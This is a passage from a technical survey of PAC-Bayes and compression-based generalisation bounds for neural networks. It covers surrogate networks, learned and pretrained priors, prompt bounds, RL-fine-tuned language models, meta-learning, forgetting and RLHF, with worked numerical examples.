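The bounds so far cover networks that someone has compressed, randomised or trained on less data. Bazinet and colleagues wanted to certify an ordinary network f without changing it. They used a second network h, the surrogate, for which a tight bound exists. Since f can err only where h errs or where the two disagree,

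R(f) ≤ R(h) + probability that f and h give different labels.

Estimating the last term requires fresh inputs but no labels, which usually cost more to collect than inputs. The surrogate's bound is computed from the labelled training data, and f may depend on those data in any way.

They tested several kinds of surrogate for a convolutional network with 0.5% test error on MNIST and a ResNet-18 with 5.8% test error on CIFAR-10. The bounds hold with 99% confidence.

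| Surrogate | Bound on f, MNIST | Bound on f, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on a random subset, with a test-set bound | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Compressed network with a trained prior | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Randomised network with a trained PAC-Bayes prior | 4.8% | 28.1% |

The surrogate with a plain test-set bound gave the best result on both datasets. The PAC-Bayes surrogate's own bound was 14.0% on CIFAR-10, but accounting for its disagreement with f doubled this, partly because of the noise in its weights. Older bounds for unmodified networks were of little use here. One based on the size of the weights was vacuous by many orders of magnitude, and another gave 90.6% on CIFAR-10, slightly worse than guessing.

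This method's only advantage is that it doesn't need labels for the images used to measure disagreement. The experiments set aside 9,000 CIFAR-10 images for this purpose. If we had their labels and f made errors on them at the same rate as on the test set, a direct test-set bound would be about 6.6%, compared with the 17.4% bound obtained through the surrogate.

The disagreement term alone also limits how much two models can differ in risk, even when neither model has a useful bound. Bazinet and colleagues used it to show that rounding the weights of the language models DistilBERT and GPT-2 to 4 bits changes their error rates by at most about 2 percentage points.

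### Learning that happens before the bound starts counting

Lotfi and colleagues argue that a PAC-Bayes bound can explain only the learning between the prior and the posterior, because training the prior adds nothing to the KL term. When they chose the subspace dimension by minimising the bound, the choice favoured putting all the learning into the prior. *Bound to Disagree* reports a similar result for compressed surrogates on CIFAR-10. After an extensive search, the best codes took up only 0.03 kilobytes, and the networks improved little, if at all, on their pretrained starting points.

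A bound with an untrained prior has to account for all the learning, so changes in the bound can be informative about generalisation. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10, the bound was 100% at every subspace dimension. Shuffling the pixels removed the advantage of convolutional networks over fully connected ones, both in the bound and in practice. Training on the full dataset at every step gave an MNIST bound of 11.2%, about the same as the 11.6% for SGD, which suggests that the noise of small batches isn't necessary for generalisation.

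They support the objection with an argument about description length. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the CIFAR-10 images, and the sender wants to transmit the 50,000 labels, each naming one of ten classes. Sending the labels directly takes 20.3 kilobytes. The sender can instead transmit a compressed network, followed by a code for the labels based on the network's predicted probabilities. This code is short if the predictions are good. With the best network, the compressed network and the code together took 8.6 kilobytes.

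Such a saving is almost never possible with random labels. There are fewer than 2^(N−c+1) codes of at most N − c bits, so at most a fraction 2^(1−c) of all label strings of N bits can be shortened by c bits. A network that fits random labels must therefore have a description about as long as the labels. For ten classes, that is ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats per example, and the PAC-Bayes-kl bound with no training errors is then at least 90%, the error rate of guessing. A short description that fits the data is therefore evidence of structure in the labels, which is what Lotfi and colleagues mean when they say that their bounds explain generalisation.

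If the prior is trained on part of the labels, the receiver does not have it, and a short code for the step from prior to posterior is not enough to recover the data. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that such bounds do not losslessly compress the training set. This is true of a single split, but the sender can also transmit the labels in successive batches. The first batch is sent uncompressed, the receiver trains a network on it, and that network helps to encode the next batch. In 2018, Blier and Ollivier found that codes of this kind compress labels much better than variational codes for the network's weights. A trained prior is therefore compatible with a description-length explanation, provided that the total code length includes the early batches, when predictions were poor.

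### What the prior has to contain

An untrained prior does not settle whether a bound explains generalisation either, because we can still ask why that prior suits the data. Picard-Weibel and colleagues proved a theorem about this for bounds that depend on the posterior only through its average empirical risk and a divergence from the prior, and that increase with both. The theorem covers the PAC-Bayes-kl bound, but not bounds that use the variance of the loss, such as the un-expected Bernstein inequality.

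For every bound in this class, the lowest value that any posterior can reach depends only on how the prior distributes its weight over values of the empirical risk. The architecture and the data affect that lowest value only through this distribution. If we spread a posterior's weight among predictors with the same empirical risk in proportion to the prior, the average empirical risk stays the same and, by Jensen's inequality, the divergence cannot increase. The best posterior therefore reweights predictors by their empirical risk alone.

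This may help explain why the KL term in the experiments of Pérez-Ortiz's group did not grow with the size of the network. The term depends on how much probability mass has to move from high-risk to low-risk predictors. The larger networks' trained priors were better, so less mass had to move. But the theorem does not explain why the larger networks learned better priors.

Although a tight bound requires the prior to give some weight to good predictors, the prior need not be good on average. Picard-Weibel and colleagues illustrate this with two predictors and n = 500 examples. One predictor makes no errors on the sample and the other is wrong half of the time. The prior gives each a weight of ½, so its average empirical risk is 25%. They use a linear bound,

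R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + λ · ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) + 1/(8nλ),

with λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The best posterior multiplies each prior weight by e^(−r/λ). This factor is 1 for the perfect predictor and e^(−50) for the other, so practically all the weight moves to the perfect one. The KL term is ln 2, and the bound is

0 + 0.01 · (0.693 + 2.996) + 0.025 = 0.062.

The posterior has a guarantee of 6.2%, far below the prior's average risk. A prior with all its weight on one predictor whose empirical risk is 10% gives a bound of 15.5%, even though its average risk is lower than the first prior's. The PAC-Bayes-kl bound reduces the 6.2% to 1.5%. A large improvement from prior to posterior can thus require only a very small penalty in the bound, so the absence of such improvements in the deep-learning experiments does not follow from the theorem.

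The paper then calculates how much weight the prior must put on good predictors for a given guarantee. For the linear bound to reach 1.5% on MNIST at 96.5% confidence, the prior must put a weight of at least 5.3 · 10^(−11) on networks with a training error below 1%, which limits the KL term to about 24 nats. Guessing each label independently would give a training error below 1.65% with a probability of less than 10^(−50,000). Even a prior that already sorts the images perfectly into 20 clusters, two for each digit, and then labels each cluster at random would get every cluster right with a probability of only 10^(−20), which is also too small.

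These requirements depend heavily on the linear bound. A tighter bound would demand less, as the paper notes, and the difference is large. For predictors without training errors, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound reaches 1.5% with a KL term of almost 900 nats. The prior with 20 clusters has a KL term of 46 nats, which gives a bound of 0.09%, and even 400 clusters would give 1.5%. The qualitative point still holds, because a prior that sorts images into pure clusters already contains most of what there is to learn.

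Picard-Weibel and colleagues doubt that deep networks have a natural prior of this kind. They point out that the outputs of very wide and deep networks with random weights hardly depend on the input. In their view, using a prior trained on part of the data confirms that the first training run generalised but does not explain why. They take the compression bounds as evidence that compressibility explains generalisation, rather than as evidence for PAC-Bayes theory.

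### What a learned prior can reveal about training

In 2020, Dziugaite and colleagues had already distinguished certifying generalisation from explaining it. They agree that someone who only wants a tight certificate should train on most of the data and hold out a small set. But they consider that set useless for understanding, because it only shows that generalisation has occurred.

They see a role for learned priors because the posterior still depends on the whole sample. In their main SGD experiments, the posterior is centred on the weights reached by training on all the data, so the KL term measures how well the first part of the data predicts those weights. They infer from how well the early batches predicted the final weights that most of the variability of SGD arises at the start of training.

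A bound with a trained prior provides information about the learning process that a test-set bound can't, but it only partly explains generalisation. If later data barely change the weights, the method is stable from that point on, which is a reason for the later part of training to generalise. Why the early part leads to good weights remains open. Dziugaite and colleagues suggest that an explanation based on stability is possible, but they do not develop it.

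The reply is weaker for the experiments in which they minimised the bound and got the best results by using about 90% of the data to train the prior. One would expect such results if the objection of Lotfi and colleagues is correct.

### Whether tight compression bounds track generalisation

If trained priors leave the early learning unexplained, bounds with untrained priors might be better candidates for explaining generalisation. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, examined whether such bounds are fragile. They call a measure of generalisation fragile if small changes in training alter it greatly while the test error stays about the same, or if it fails to respond when the data become harder. For example, switching optimisers for a ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST reduced a popular measure based on the size of the weights from about 100,000 to about 0.1, although the test error hardly changed.

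When the compression bound of Lotfi and colleagues was computed on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for training sets of different sizes, the compressed networks had a high training error, which rose towards the test error as the sample grew. Ordinary networks fit their training data almost perfectly, so much of the bound's numerical value came from errors that compression had introduced. The published figures are consistent with this, since a bound of 58.2% on CIFAR-10 with a code of 1.2 kilobytes corresponds to a training error of roughly 30%. The bound may explain why a heavily compressed network generalises, but people use the uncompressed one.

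They also found that the KL term stayed almost constant as the sample grew, and concluded that it does not capture the difficulty of learning. This criticism is less convincing, because we should expect a constant KL term when the subspace dimension is fixed. A code for 1,000 coordinates with seven levels takes at most about 2,800 bits plus a small overhead, whatever the data are. Lotfi and colleagues choose the dimension to suit the dataset, and their best values rose from 1,000 on MNIST to 3,500 on CIFAR-10 and 10,000 on CIFAR-100.

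Zhang and Louis favour a bound based on the probability p that a network with random weights fits the whole training set. If the prior is the distribution of random networks and the posterior is the same distribution restricted to networks that fit the data, the KL term is exactly ln(1/p). With 10,000 examples and p = e^(−1,000), the PAC-Bayes-kl bound is 9.6%. The probability p is the weight an untrained prior gives to perfect predictors, the kind of quantity Picard-Weibel and colleagues identify as decisive.

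On two-class versions of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, this bound was close to the test error. It was higher on harder datasets and fell with sample size, as the test error did. On Fashion-MNIST it also rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels. For these tasks at least, random networks seem to give more weight to good predictors than the argument about very deep networks implies.

These probabilities are too small to measure by drawing random networks, so Zhang and Louis approximate them with a Gaussian process, a model of how very wide random networks behave. The approximation leaves out feature learning, in which finite networks adapt their internal representations to the data. The bound also involves no training run, so it can't reflect the choice of optimiser. It applies to a random network that fits the data rather than the one that SGD finds.

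## Pretrained models and earlier tasks as the source of the prior, from 2014 onwards

When an analyst splits a dataset, the examples that train the prior cannot also evaluate the bound. Training the prior on other data avoids this loss. For example, a model pretrained on a general corpus can supply the prior for a specialised task, which leaves the whole specialised dataset for fine-tuning and evaluation. The conditioning argument for priors learned from separate data covers this case because the earlier data need not come from the same distribution. The two datasets must still be separate, and outsiders cannot check this for most large models.

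### What fine-tuning costs

The usual prior is Gaussian noise of spread s around the pretrained weights w0, and the posterior is the same noise around the fine-tuned weights w. *LENSLLM* (2025), a paper on choosing which language model to fine-tune, uses this kind of prior and posterior. The KL term is then

KL = |w − w0|² / (2s²),

the squared distance moved in fine-tuning over twice the noise variance.

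Suppose a network has 100 million weights and fine-tuning changes a typical weight by 0.00003. The weights then move a total distance of 0.3, and with s = 0.01 the KL term is 450 nats. With 10,000 examples, an empirical risk of 5% and δ = 0.05, the bound on the risk is 14.4%. If the prior were instead centred on random weights at a distance of 10 from w, the KL term would be 500,000 nats and the bound would be vacuous.

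The small KL term depends on the network keeping its 5% empirical risk under the noise. Noise of spread 0.01 on 100 million weights moves the network a distance of about 100, over 300 times as far as fine-tuning did. Halving the spread s raises the KL term to 1,800 nats and the limit on the risk to 28%. Freezing the pretrained weights and training a small number of new ones eases the problem, because the noise can then be confined to the new weights.

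### When the corpus contains the evaluation data

The analyst may fine-tune on the evaluation sample for any number of epochs, since the posterior may depend on it. But the sample must be independent of the pretraining corpus and of every choice made in building the model, including the architecture, the filtering of the corpus and the checkpoint released, or the bound needs a correction. If a developer trained 50 models without the sample and used it only to pick the best, the correction is ln 50, or 3.9 nats. If the sample was in the corpus, the correction depends on how strongly the weights reflect it, and ordinary pretraining has no proven privacy or stability guarantee that would limit that dependence.

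Suppose a model errs on 30% of new questions, but 2,000 of the 10,000 evaluation questions were in its corpus and it has memorised their answers. Its measured error rate is about 24%. With the pretrained model as both prior and posterior, the KL term is zero and the formula gives an upper bound of 25.8% on the risk, which is false because the true risk is 30%.

Overlap can also change which population the guarantee covers. Suppose a benchmark of 100,000 questions was in the pretraining corpus, and the analyst draws 10,000 of them at random after pretraining. Given the benchmark, the draw is independent of the model, so the bound is valid. But it limits the average error over those 100,000 questions and gives no guarantee for new ones.

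If the corpus is open, the analyst can search it and remove the overlapping examples from the evaluation sample. The remaining examples still represent the task if leakage did not depend on the examples' content. If the analyst knows only that at most 2,000 examples leaked, they can assume the worst case, in which all the errors fall on the other 8,000. In the example above, this gives an empirical risk of 30% and a valid limit of 32.1%.

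When the pretraining corpus is unknown, the safest option is to collect examples after the developer has frozen the weights. These examples may resemble older material, as long as future examples from the same source would resemble it equally. Private records that never left an organisation can also be used. Neither option is available for an old public benchmark, so the analyst would need a model with a documented corpus.

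### Transfer between image datasets

In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues computed transfer-learning bounds by starting their compressed networks from pretrained weights instead of random ones. The prior then gives higher probability to networks whose difference from the pretrained one has a shorter code. The table compares their 95% confidence bounds with and without pretraining. The last column gives the bounds they obtained for the same transfer tasks with the method of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

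| Target | Pretraining data | Bound, random start | Bound, pretrained start | Older method, pretrained start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SVHN | 11.6% | 9.0% | 16.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 32.8% | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 58.2% | 35.1% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | 94.6% | 81.3% | 98.1% |

Lotfi and colleagues left out ImageNet as a target because their pretrained checkpoint was trained on it. On CIFAR-10, starting from the pretrained checkpoint lowered the bound by 23 percentage points without using any evaluation data. A prior trained on 80% of CIFAR-10 gave a tighter bound of 16.6%, even though it left only 20% of the data for evaluation. They also note that transfer can fail when the target task is very different, because a network that suits it may have a long code relative to the pretrained weights. Like bounds whose priors are trained on part of the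 target data, these bounds account only for learning that happens after the prior is fixed.

### Prompts measured against a language model

A prompt steers a language model without changing its weights. Prompts are sequences of discrete tokens, so a bound can cover one exact prompt without adding noise. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used a language model's probabilities as the prior over prompts. The KL term for a prompt is −ln P(prompt), which is small for short, fluent prompts. For image classification with thousands of examples, the bounds were often within a few percentage points of the test error.

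With little data, the same KL terms are too large. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, reduced them by conditioning the language model on a second text, the prior prompt, which describes the task. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to detect hate speech in online comments, and ran an automatic search that edited prompts to minimise either the error or the bound. The bounds hold with 90% confidence. The search tested some prompts on more examples than others, so the last column gives the values they recalculated using 160 examples for every prompt.

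| Task prompt | Prior prompt | KL term in nats | Training error | Test error | Bound | Bound at 160 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | Empty | 39.6 | 20.0% | 14.5% | 198% | 82% |
| Handwritten | Task description | 26.9 | 17.5% | 14.5% | 150% | 64% |
| Optimised for accuracy | Task description | 83.3 | 8.7% | 14.1% | 163% | 95% |
| Optimised for the bound | Empty | 44.5 | 13.3% | 14.9% | 88% | 73% |
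| Optimised for the bound | Task description | 17.4 | 13.1% | 11.2% | 47% | 47% |
| Optimised for the bound | Learned | 28.9 | 13.3% | 10.4% | 70% | 59% |

Optimising for accuracy produced a long definition of hate speech, which had the lowest training error and the largest KL term. Optimising for the bound with the task description produced "Is this hate speech?". The test errors are too close to rank the methods, since all their 95% confidence intervals overlap.

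The task description is a legitimate prior because it reflects knowledge of the task, not of the labelled examples. The learned prior prompt is more doubtful because Madras and colleagues optimised it to predict four successful prompts from an earlier run on the same task. The bound in the last row is valid only if that run used different examples from those used to compute the bound. Their theorem meets this condition by splitting the data. The comments are also public, so Gemini's pretraining data may have included them with their labels.

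A test-set bound is tighter here too. If a prompt is written without looking at the data, its bound needs no KL term. An error rate of 20% on 160 examples then gives a risk bound of 27% at 90% confidence, well below the best bound in the table.

### Fine-tuned language models

By 2024, researchers had applied compression bounds to large language models. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that these bounds covered compressed versions, such as LLaMA 2 with its weights rounded to 2 bits, and not necessarily the original models. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) instead compressed only the change made by fine-tuning. They used the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B as a fixed starting point and trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks with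 automatically checkable answers.

Language models generate answers at random, and the distribution of answers changes with the weights. To separate the two, Zhu and colleagues used the Gumbel-max trick. At each step, they add noise from one fixed distribution to the model's scores for all possible tokens and pick the token with the highest total. This has the same effect as ordinary sampling, but the noise can now count as part of the data, independent of the weights. For m prompts with k answers each, and a change that takes C bits to encode, the true accuracy is with probability at least 1 − δ no lower than

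measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√k) · √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) ).

To keep C small, they first trained a "teacher" by ordinary fine-tuning. They then trained a "student" to imitate the teacher token by token, changing only a few numbers that control fixed directions in the weights, and rounded each number to one of five levels. The bound counts only the student's code, however long the teacher's is. On average, the teacher's change was 14,796 times as large as the student's, and the student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. Training the student directly by reinforcement learning lowered the bound by 15% on average.

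As a rough illustration, a code of 5,000 bits gives a penalty of 7.0 percentage points with the 456,285 prompts of their mathematics dataset and k = 64. They measured accuracy on a random subsample of 4,096 prompts, which adds another 2.2 points. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, their guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's.

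These are strong results for a bound evaluated on training data, but a held-out set would give a stronger certificate. Setting aside 4,096 prompts, less than 1% of even the smallest dataset, gives a margin of 1.9 points by Hoeffding's inequality. The held-out bound would also apply directly to the teacher, avoiding the 6 to 11 points lost to imitation and rounding in three of the four domains. The compression bound adds evidence that the useful part of the fine-tuning has a very short description relative to the original model.

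The guarantee also depends on Qwen's pretraining data. The general-knowledge data include public benchmarks such as MMLU, ARC and MedQA. If Qwen was pretrained on questions from these benchmarks, its original weights depend on the evaluation data and the bound's proof no longer applies. Zhu and colleagues list shifts in the data distribution and the model's modest size as limitations, but don't mention this possible overlap. In the database task, the 2.5 million synthetic queries may not be independent of one another, because they concern only 16,583 databases. The sample size supports a guarantee for new queries about those databases, but a much weaker one for new databases.

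Other work uses pretrained models as priors without computing a numerical bound. In *Portable Reward Tuning*, Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) train a separate reward model that can adjust the outputs of different pretrained models, so users don't have to repeat fine-tuning for each new model. Their prior is a distribution over pretrained models, and their posterior is the distribution of those models after adjustment. They acknowledge that nobody can compute the KL divergence between the two.

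### Priors learned from many tasks

A learner can also extract the prior from a series of smaller tasks instead of one large model. Pentina and Lampert (2014), in *A PAC-Bayesian bound for Lifelong Learning*, assumed that tasks are drawn independently from a fixed "task environment", just as examples are drawn independently within a task. The learner starts with a hyperprior H, a distribution over priors that it fixes in advance. After seeing T tasks, it replaces H with a hyperposterior G. For a new task, it draws a prior P from G and trains a posterior Q(S, P) on the new sample S.

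In *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory*, Amit and Meir (2018) used a two-level argument to prove a potentially tighter bound, which they turned into a training objective for neural networks.

We apply the ordinary PAC-Bayes theorem within task i, which has n_i examples, to pairs of a prior and a predictor. To sample a pair from the reference distribution, we draw a prior P from H and then a predictor from P. To sample from the trained distribution, we draw P from G and then a predictor from Q(S_i, P). The KL divergence of the trained distribution from the reference is KL(G‖H) + K_i by the chain rule, where K_i is the average of KL(Q(S_i, P)‖P) over priors P drawn from G.

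Across tasks, each whole task plays the part of a single example, and its loss is the risk of the predictor that the learner trains on it. The sample size at this level is T. Combining the levels with a union bound and Pinsker's inequality, we find that with probability at least 1 − δ the expected risk on a new task is at most the average empirical risk on the observed tasks plus

average over i of √( (KL(G‖H) + K_i + ln(4T√n_i/δ)) / (2n_i) ) + √( (KL(G‖H) + ln(4√T/δ)) / (2T) ).

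The bound thus divides the penalty for learning the prior by the number of tasks, and each task's own penalty by that task's sample size. The following margins are for 1,000 examples per task, KL(G‖H) = 5 nats, K_i = 50 nats and δ = 0.05.

| Observed tasks | Margin within tasks | Margin across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 points | 52 points |
| 1,000 | 19 points | 8 points |

Twenty tasks are too few for a useful guarantee, no matter how many examples each contains. Five nats is also a low estimate for a neural network, because the learned prior has at least as many parameters as the network has weights.

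The second square root is needed only for tasks whose data have not yet arrived. Once a new task has its own 1,000 examples, the analyst can hold the earlier tasks fixed and treat the prior learned from them as an ordinary separate-data prior. With a KL term of 50 nats, the margin is 17 points. This bound has no KL(G‖H) term and does not assume that the tasks are related. If they are unrelated, the learned prior will fit badly and the KL term will be large, but the bound will still hold.

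Bounds for future tasks require much stronger assumptions. The future tasks must come from the same environment as the observed ones, a condition that *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Meta-learning with Data-Dependent Prior* (2021) retains, and the learner must train on them in the same way. The bound limits only the average error over new tasks, and the error on a particular task can be much higher. In *Lifelong Learning with Non-i.i.d. Tasks* (2015), Pentina and Lampert relaxed the first assumption. They allowed tasks from the same environment to depend on each other, and they also allowed the environment to change over time, in which case the learner looks for a transferable procedure instead of a fixed prior.

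*More Flexible PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning by Learning Learning Algorithms* (2024) replaces the distribution over priors with one over learning algorithms, because many practical methods don't pass a prior from one task to the next. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) applies the two-level structure to prompting, with one prior over the contexts a user might supply and another over the model's parameters.

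### The guarantee for an old task

A model trained on a sequence of tasks may get worse at an old task as it adapts to a new one. An analyst who has kept the old sample can still apply the original theorem to the latest posterior, but the KL term is now that posterior's divergence from the original prior. Suppose the old task has 10,000 examples, and later training increases this divergence from 500 to 1,500 nats. Even if the error on the old sample stays at 5%, the bound on the old task's risk rises from 15.0% to 25.6%.

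Without the old sample, the analyst must rely on the old posterior's guarantee. Pinsker's inequality, applied to distributions over predictors, implies that moving from Q_old to Q_new raises the risk on any task by at most √(KL(Q_new‖Q_old)/2). This bound allows an increase of 10 percentage points at 0.02 nats and 100 at 2 nats, so it is too loose to be useful for realistic training.

Friedman and Meir (2024), in *Data-dependent and Oracle Bounds on Forgetting in Continual Learning*, use the new task's data instead. They apply the change of measure with Q_old as the prior to the difference between a predictor's risk on the old task and its empirical risk on the new one. For a loss between 0 and 1, n new examples and a λ fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

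R_old(Q_new) ≤ r_new(Q_new) + ( KL(Q_new‖Q_old) + ln(1/δ) ) / λ + λ/(8n) + D,

where D = (1/λ) · ln( average over h from Q_old of exp( λ(R_old(h) − R_new(h)) ) ).

The term D measures how much the two tasks differ. It is zero if they have the same distribution and large if Q_old gives enough weight to predictors that do well on the new task but badly on the old one. Computing D requires knowing both distributions, but D does not depend on Q_new, so a learner can minimise the rest of the bound without knowing D.

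The bound can be nearly exact or very loose. Suppose nearly all predictors in Q_old have an error rate of 5% on the old task and 50% on the new one, and a fraction e^(−1000) have these rates reversed. Training on the new task moves all the weight to this fraction, so the KL term is 1,000 nats and the risk on the old task rises from 5% to 50%. With n = 10,000, λ = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the old task's risk is 52.6%, close to the true 50%. If the posterior had not moved at all, the true risk would be 5%, but the bound would still be 47.6%. The new sample contains no direct evidence that the model has kept its old ability.

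Friedman and Meir get clearer results for a Gibbs posterior trained on the new data, with base distribution Q_old and inverse temperature λ. If D is at most ε, the old task's risk increases in expectation by at most λ/(8n) + 2ε, which is 0.01 + 2ε when n = 10,000 and λ = 800. They also relate forgetting to whether the same predictors do well on both tasks. When good predictors for one task tend to be bad for the other, their improved bounds no longer apply, and the new task cannot be learned without forgetting unless the initial prior was already close to ideal.

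### Fresh trajectories and fresh prompts

In reinforcement learning, the learner's own behaviour generates the data, so there is no ready-made split between data for the prior and data for evaluation. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, split the data by time, so the prior may depend on earlier tasks or past trajectories while the bound uses new ones. They bound the discounted return of simulated robots directly, whereas the certificates from recursive bounds apply to predicted returns.

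Every 20,000 steps, the algorithm collects 100 new trajectories with the current policy and splits them in two. It uses the first part to adjust the posterior and the second to compute the certificate. Between these updates, it moves the prior part of the way towards the current posterior, which keeps the KL term from growing too large. This is valid because the next certificate will use trajectories that have not yet been collected. The posterior does not depend on the second part either, so a test-set bound with no KL term would also hold. Each certificate has 90% confidence, and a run of a million steps produces about 50 of them. For all of them to hold simultaneously with 90% confidence, the confidence term would have to grow by ln 50.

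Steps within a trajectory depend on each other, and the bound accounts for this through the mixing time, roughly the number of steps until the starting state has little effect on the current one. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, 100 trajectories and a KL term of 10 nats, the margin is 2.5 at a mixing time of 1 and 25 at a mixing time of 100. The largest possible return is about 100. Zitouni and colleagues estimate the mixing time from the data and use the largest estimate so far. If that estimate is still too low, the certificate is tighter than the bound justifies.

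To train a language model on human feedback, people first compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, require the prior to be independent of the evaluation prompts and of the answers sampled for them (rollouts). Pretraining data, example answers and human comparisons may all shape the prior if they don't involve the evaluation prompts. The reward model must meet the same condition, because the proof treats it as fixed when the prompts are drawn. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) centres its prior on the pretrained language model and likewise requires the prior to be independent of the sample in the bound.

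This kind of training usually includes a KL penalty of its own, which limits how far the model's answers drift from those of a reference model. It compares distributions over answers, whereas the KL term in the bound compares distributions over weights, so a small penalty does not imply a small KL term. In practice, developers estimate the penalty from samples and clip extreme values at a threshold τ. With n prompts, k rollouts per prompt and a penalty of strength β, the sampling error in Tang and colleagues' bound is at most

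(1 + 2βτ) · (1 + 1/√k) · √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(8/δ)) / (2n) ).

Choosing among M checkpoints saved before evaluation adds the usual ln M nats to the complexity term. For rewards between 0 and 1, with 5,000 prompts, four rollouts per prompt, β = 0.05, τ = 10 and δ = 0.05, the sampling error is at most 0.085 for the best of 20 checkpoints and at most 0.063 for a single checkpoint fixed in advance.

Two further terms do not shrink with more prompts. The first is the bias from clipping the penalty. The second is the reward model's typical error on its own training distribution, multiplied by a factor that grows as the language model's answers move away from that distribution. If the typical error is 0.1 and the factor is 3, the second term is 0.3, which is several times what choosing the checkpoint adds to the bound. Using a prior that meets the independence requirement does not reduce this term.
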